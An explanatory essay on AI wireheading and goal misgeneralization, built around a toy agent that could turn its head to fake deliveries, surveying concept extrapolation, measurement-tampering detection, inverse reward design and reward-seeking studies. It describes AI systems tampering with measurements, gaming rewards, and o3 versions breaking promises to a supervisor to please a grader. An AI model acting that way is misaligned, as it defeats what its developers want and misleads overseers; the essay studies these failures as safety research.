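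Of these experiments, the closest to wireheading uses a benchmark from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In measurement tampering, an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. In the "Diamond in a Vault" task, Daniels and colleagues trained ACE on trustworthy cases and then gave it unlabelled cases that might involve tampering. One head was meant to follow the measurements and the other the real outcome. Since nobody tampers when the outcome is good, they used only one of the two lists. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method, which also looks for measurements that contradict one another. On a second task, using generated stories, ACE beat the simpler methods but not the best one.

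Daniels and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses in ACE. First, the user has to choose the bound. The researchers suggest trying many values and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss, but they use the true answers to help set the threshold for a noticeable rise. Second, the heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

That second problem affects the whole approach. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data had the wrong mix rate. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. They conclude that diversity works only if the network is already biased towards the right kind of feature.

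### How many candidates are worth having

Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads. They also proved that for *N* new pictures there can be 2*N* − 1 candidates that all do no better than a random guess, even though any two of them agree on at most half the pictures.

Armstrong's double-digit pictures show why there are so many candidates. If the top and bottom digits can vary separately, there are four combinations, but the labels cover only zero above zero and one above one. A rule can classify each of the other two as zero or one, so four rules fit the labels. One uses only the top digit, another uses only the bottom digit, a third outputs "one" if either digit is a one, and the fourth outputs "one" only if both are. With *n* features that vary separately, there are 2^(2ⁿ − 2) possible rules, which is 64 for three features and 16,384 for four.

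Most of these rules are useless, and people wouldn't even think of them. Which ones are useful depends on which features vary independently in the unlabelled data. Armstrong told AXRP that if the data contained many digits whose left and right halves had been swapped separately, the useful features would no longer be the top and bottom digits.

### What the fixed agent would see on its walks

To use a method like DivDis or ACE, the fixed agent could store short clips from its training with their rewards, then collect new clips after the release. It could train several network heads to agree on the old clips and differ on some of the new ones. Of the four illustrative goals, VIEW and HANDOVER would be fairly easy to separate this way, because they conflict in one direction when the agent turns its head and can conflict in the other when it uses the laser from somewhere else.

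VIEW and POST are harder for these algorithms. POST never rewards anything that VIEW doesn't, so they can disagree only when VIEW gives a reward and POST doesn't. DivDis would penalise the pair because they aren't independent, and the version of ACE with two equal lists would also need cases where only POST gives a reward, which don't exist. An experimenter could use a single list, as in the tampering test, or a variant of ACE that pools both lists. But this requires knowing in advance how the candidates are related. Without that knowledge, the agent could easily miss the ultra-conservative extension, which Armstrong considered obvious.

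The agent's own behaviour would also determine the mix rate. Suppose that in 1,000 clips from its walks, only 30 show a cube sliding into the corner because the agent moved. An ACE bound of 10% would select 100 clips for disagreement, at least 70 of which are unrelated to the difference between VIEW and POST. The agent could collect more useful clips by turning its head often while cubes are in view. More walking of the same kind might not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that even unlimited data may not separate two features if their relationship doesn't vary noticeably between environments, and predicts that a few varied environments can help more than many similar ones. HANDOVER and CHAIN have this problem if the neighbours deliver every cube.

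None of these experiments changes the agent's viewpoint. CoinRun looks the same after the coin moves, and the birds, faces and digits appear in the same kind of picture throughout. The networks have to decide which familiar feature matters, whereas the once-fixed agent has to connect the corner of a flat picture with a place in space that it can now see from any side. The experimenters also knew which two candidate goals they wanted, and the ACE agent in CoinRun could recognise both from a pair of consecutive images. CHAIN depends on what happens to a cube at the far end of the map, perhaps long after the agent last saw it. To consider that goal, the agent would have to review its stored clips using its new world-model and work out where those cubes went after they left the picture.

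## Choosing among the candidates and ruling out wireheading

Suppose the fixed agent has listed all four candidate goals from the earlier table: VIEW (cubes in the corner of its view), POST (the same, but only from its original post), HANDOVER (cubes at the pick-up point) and CHAIN (cubes at the end of the chain). It still has to choose among them, which Armstrong's third aim addresses. If the agent could recognise VIEW as the wireheaded goal, as Armstrong hoped, it could rule it out and would have no reason left to turn its head.

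### Recognising wireheading

Armstrong had defined wireheading more precisely two years earlier, in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019). The goal need not be explicit under his definition, but the agent's manipulation must leave the narrow measurement channel unable to measure that goal.

Armstrong's main example is an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its own reward counter, sets all the world's barometers to a high reading, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a terrible outcome, but he doesn't count it as wireheading, because the AI would actually be changing the whole atmosphere. A single dome around the planet wouldn't count either. Since small domes could grow and merge into one big one, there have to be unclear cases in between.

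Turning the head fits the definition well, because a cube's place in the picture then no longer shows whether it has reached the pick-up point. Whether a channel is narrow depends on how much else there is in the agent's world. Armstrong discusses an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that went round in circles hitting the same targets. He thought this probably wasn't wireheading, because the game contains little else, but that the same behavior in the city-building game SimCity would come closer. By that standard, the corner of the view became a narrow channel only when the agent started walking around, because until then the picture was its whole world.

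The definition only works if there is a goal to compare with. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, from earlier in 2019, Armstrong imagined an AI that tricks a human tester into pressing a button to approve its behaviour. This looks like wireheading, unless the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the developers just want the button pressed so that the inspector leaves. The software and its behaviour are the same in both cases. Similarly, an agent that turns its head is doing its job if its designers wanted black cubes in the corner of its picture. The agent can't rule out VIEW without some idea of what they wanted.

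By 2022, Armstrong hoped to get around this. He told AXRP that he gave 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough to rule it out without much reference to anyone's values. The idea is that the real goal concerns a much larger part of the universe than the small part wireheading affects. A test based on this would probably catch the turned head, but the carbon dioxide would easily pass it. Preferring large effects would also favour CHAIN over HANDOVER for no good reason.

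Rohin Shah, who later commented on the fixed-agent proposal, saw wireheading as a fuzzy part of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but not the intention behind it. He would have been surprised by a method that solved all wireheading but not specification gaming, because he saw no particular features that set wireheading apart. He did think that some kinds of wireheading, such as tampering with the reward itself, have such features and could have solutions. The cube example seems to support his view. It is easy to imagine a filter against turning the head, but it would miss sweeping one cube across the view over and over, which does move a cube but is just as useless.

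### Real features and detector readings

Armstrong's 2020 framework included a way for an AI to detect the risk of wireheading by itself. An AI that sorts red cubes from blue eggs could describe them with ten features: five for the objects' properties and five for its detectors' readings of them. During training the two sets always match, so the AI might learn to maximise the detector signals. Once its world-model includes situations in which a detector is wrong, the reward splinters, and the AI can detect that it may be about to wirehead. It can then ask for more information or follow a built-in rule against wireheading.

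The fixed agent would need one feature for a cube at the pick-up point and another for a black patch in the corner of its picture, and it would have to know which of the two is the reading. That seems feasible for an agent that understands its own camera, since covering the lens removes the patch but not the cube.

Armstrong told AXRP that the wireheaded goal is always the best explanation of the training data, because it fits perfectly. His example was an AI trained on videos of happy people. He strongly believed that the intended goal, making real people happy, would rank a little lower but still far above goals involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, though he said he had not proven this. If he is right, an AI could rule out the wireheaded goal and find something close to the intended one next on its list.

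This may not hold for the cubes. All four goals fit the training rewards perfectly, so their order depends only on their simplicity. The simplest after VIEW may well be POST, which only adds a condition to VIEW. The agent would then return to its post permanently, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

### Combining the candidates

An agent that can't tell which goal is right can look for behaviour that does reasonably well on all of them. What it ends up doing depends on how it combines the scores. Here are several rules, applied to the three policies and four goals from before:

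| Rule | Stay at the post | Turn the head | Carry cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score on any goal | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 10 | **15** | 7.5 |
| Average after dividing by each goal's maximum | **0.625** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum of square roots | **12.6** | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Scaled average with three versions of VIEW | 0.47 | **0.50** | 0.17 |

With the worst-case rule in the first row, the agent stays at its post because that is the only policy that scores points on every goal. With a plain average, it turns its head, but only because VIEW offers so many points. Points on different goals have no common unit. If CHAIN awarded ten points per cube instead of one, carrying would have the highest average, 75. Dividing each goal's scores by the highest score available for that goal removes the effect of these arbitrary scales, and the agent stays at its post again.

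The choice of rule still matters if VIEW is removed beforehand. Staying and carrying both average 10 across the three remaining goals, so an agent using the plain average would have to choose between them at random.

The square roots give diminishing returns, so each further point on a goal counts for less than the one before. Armstrong favoured something like this. He noted on AXRP that people can't say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most of their possible answers don't lead to a world without art or without people. He suggested adding the logarithms of the scores, but called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". With logarithms, a score of zero on any goal counts as minus infinity, so staying is the only acceptable policy in the table.

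Diminishing returns don't necessarily stop the wireheading, though. If the agent can divide its time, and its scores shrink in proportion, it maximizes the sum of their square roots by turning its head for about 14 minutes of every hour and working the other 46. It then delivers 7.7 cubes an hour instead of 10. Armstrong accepted this kind of compromise, writing that an AI with diminishing returns might fill the universe with videos of happy humans but would also act to make humans happy.

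One commenter objected that this might work with two hypotheses but not in a detailed world-model with exponentially many, where the weight on happy humans would be exponentially small. The last row of the table shows the problem on a small scale. There the agent lists three versions of VIEW that score the policies alike, perhaps because they differ only slightly in where the edge of the corner lies. Turning the head then wins even with scaled scores, and it wins with square roots by 23.2 to 19.0.

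Another commenter replied that the good hypothesis would also have exponentially many variants, and that what matters is the total weight of all the goals whose pursuit makes people happy. The response was that this holds only if the extra details are irrelevant to what people want. When more of them matter, the space of all goals grows much faster than the space of good ones. Nobody in the exchange gave numbers, and the outcome probably depends on how the AI generates its candidates. A method that looks for candidates that disagree, like those tried on image classifiers, would be unlikely to list VIEW three times.

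Duplicate candidates don't affect the worst-case rule, since the lowest score stays the same, but a single perverse candidate can make it fail. For example, a candidate might match CHAIN until the release and afterwards subtract a point for every cube delivered. Staying at the post would then have a worst score of −10, while turning the head would still have 0. Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that conservative combinations don't really work for strictly antagonistic goals. The agent therefore needs a way to discard unnatural candidates before it applies the rule.

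### Inverse reward design

The existing method that Shah thought of when he read Armstrong's proposal uses the worst-case rule. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

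*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × average true reward earned in training by an agent following the written one).

The number *β* represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability for each possible true reward.

In the cubes example, if the designer wrote down VIEW, an agent pursuing it from the post earns 10 points an hour on each of the four goals. No behaviour at the post distinguishes between the goals, so the evidence favours none of them and the agent's probabilities don't change. Inverse reward design is useful here because the agent recognises that it doesn't know what the designer wanted, but the method doesn't identify the intended goal.

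Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of squares in which a robot has to reach a target. The designer knew about grass and dirt but forgot about lava. In the test closest to wireheading, two sensors always agreed about the terrain during training, but later some new squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for these squares, while a robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method worked less well in a harder version, where the robot had no feature for lava and the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier.

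The researchers didn't average over the possible rewards because that amounts to planning with one average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. They used the worst case instead, but found that the result depends on where each reward function's zero is set. They got the best results by comparing scores with what the robot would have experienced in training. For the fixed agent, that means subtracting 10 from every number in the original table. Staying then has a worst score of 0 and the other policies have a worst score of −10, so the agent returns to its post, as in Armstrong's ultra-conservative extension.

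Choosing a different zero changes the result. If the agent measures its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible score on each goal, its largest regret is 50 for staying, 30 for turning its head and 60 for carrying. An agent that minimizes its largest regret would turn its head.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Gleave pointed out that Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations or from people's comparisons also keep a distribution over reward functions, as inverse reward design does. Shah agreed, but didn't think their research centre in Berkeley had experience with versions of those methods that use deep neural networks. The original inverse reward design method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and its rewards are weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can't be expected to work unless the rewards it considers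 include one close to the true reward.

### What caution costs and what a question is worth

If CHAIN is the right goal, an agent that stays at its post delivers 10 cubes an hour when it could deliver 30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same drawback in their robot, which avoids lava but would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Armstrong wanted an AI to become conservative when its reward splinters and very conservative when it splinters a lot.

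Armstrong also planned to reduce this conservatism afterwards. In a companion proposal, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* (2021), he expected the first version of an agent to be far too conservative. The agent then learns which side effects are acceptable by watching what usually happens around it. For example, people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. The fixed agent could likewise watch what happens to cubes after they leave its neighbour. If they all travel to the far side of the map, that is some evidence for CHAIN, though it doesn't show that anyone would welcome an agent leaving its post.

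Asking a human would be quicker, if the agent asks a question whose answer could change what it does. If it asks "Should I turn my head to get cubes into the corner?" and the answer is no, a cautious agent carries on as before. A yes to "May I carry cubes to the end of the chain myself, if more of them get there?" could triple its deliveries. In CoinRun, one bit of human information helped the ACE agent more than averaging its two candidates did. But Armstrong told AXRP that asking humans was a stopgap for current systems, which are much less intelligent than people, and that it would ultimately not work.

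An agent also has to notice when it should ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a CoinRun agent that could request help when it was unsure which action to take. Asking for help improved its results, but when the coin was in the middle of a level, the agent rarely asked until it had passed the coin, and then it asked repeatedly.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026) summarises later CoinRun experiments, which had moderate success at best. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help in randomly chosen levels. The best method asked for help at random moments during a level. This works because an agent still wandering after a long time has probably missed the coin, and because going to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

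Plaut and his collaborators also proved that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. Whether the fixed agent asks for help depends on that measure. If it compares pictures, the view after turning its head to put a cube in the corner looks just like the view after completing its task, so the agent sees no reason to ask.

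In other settings, caution can improve safety with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 tasks that used software tools. Adding instructions to quit in risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. It isn't clear how much of the effect came from quitting and how much from reminding the models about safety.

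### Training where the goals conflict

Designers could avoid much of this by changing the training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse could do well by just going there. With ordinary training, it kept going to the corner instead of finding the cheese until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

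In minimax-regret training, a second algorithm searches for mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the mouse is trained on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these will tend to be the mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner. All the versions tested worked when only 1% of the original mazes were of this kind, and some worked with fewer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within *ε* of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best possible score after deployment, as long as the new situations are within the range the search covers. Their practical algorithms fall short of this guarantee. In a game with keys and chests, the most flexible one did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the regret from experience.

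This regret is over different mazes under one known goal, unlike the regret over different goals that made the fixed agent turn its head. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the mouse can train in mazes where the goals conflict and gets a reliable reward there. The fixed agent has neither advantage, since it can't turn its head during training and gets no rewards afterwards. If a designer let it turn its head during training and rewarded it properly, it would probably learn not to do so just for points. But the designer would first have to choose between HANDOVER and CHAIN, a choice Armstrong's experiment leaves to the agent.

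### Which goal trained models follow

Language models now provide some evidence on what happens when a measurement and the intended goal differ. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the models did what their developers wanted or what the models believed would be rewarded by their grader, the process that scores their answers. When the two agree, a model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

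The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

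Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on a model that another group had trained to cheat on tests, using a harmless choice between two styles of Python code. The model's use of one style changed by 86 percentage points depending on which style it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 points for the same model without the training to cheat.

This gives some support to Armstrong's view that the measured goal is a strong competitor, and suggests that more training can strengthen it. It doesn't show that the intended goal ranks close behind. The models also weren't wireheading in his sense, since they did what they thought the grader would reward and didn't tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to be hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

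An experimenter could run a similar test on the fixed agent before releasing it. One copy would learn from videos that the neighbour now collects cubes on the left, and another would learn that the neighbour still collects them on the right. If both copies kept moving cubes to the bottom right of the view, the experimenter would have reason to expect them to turn their heads later.
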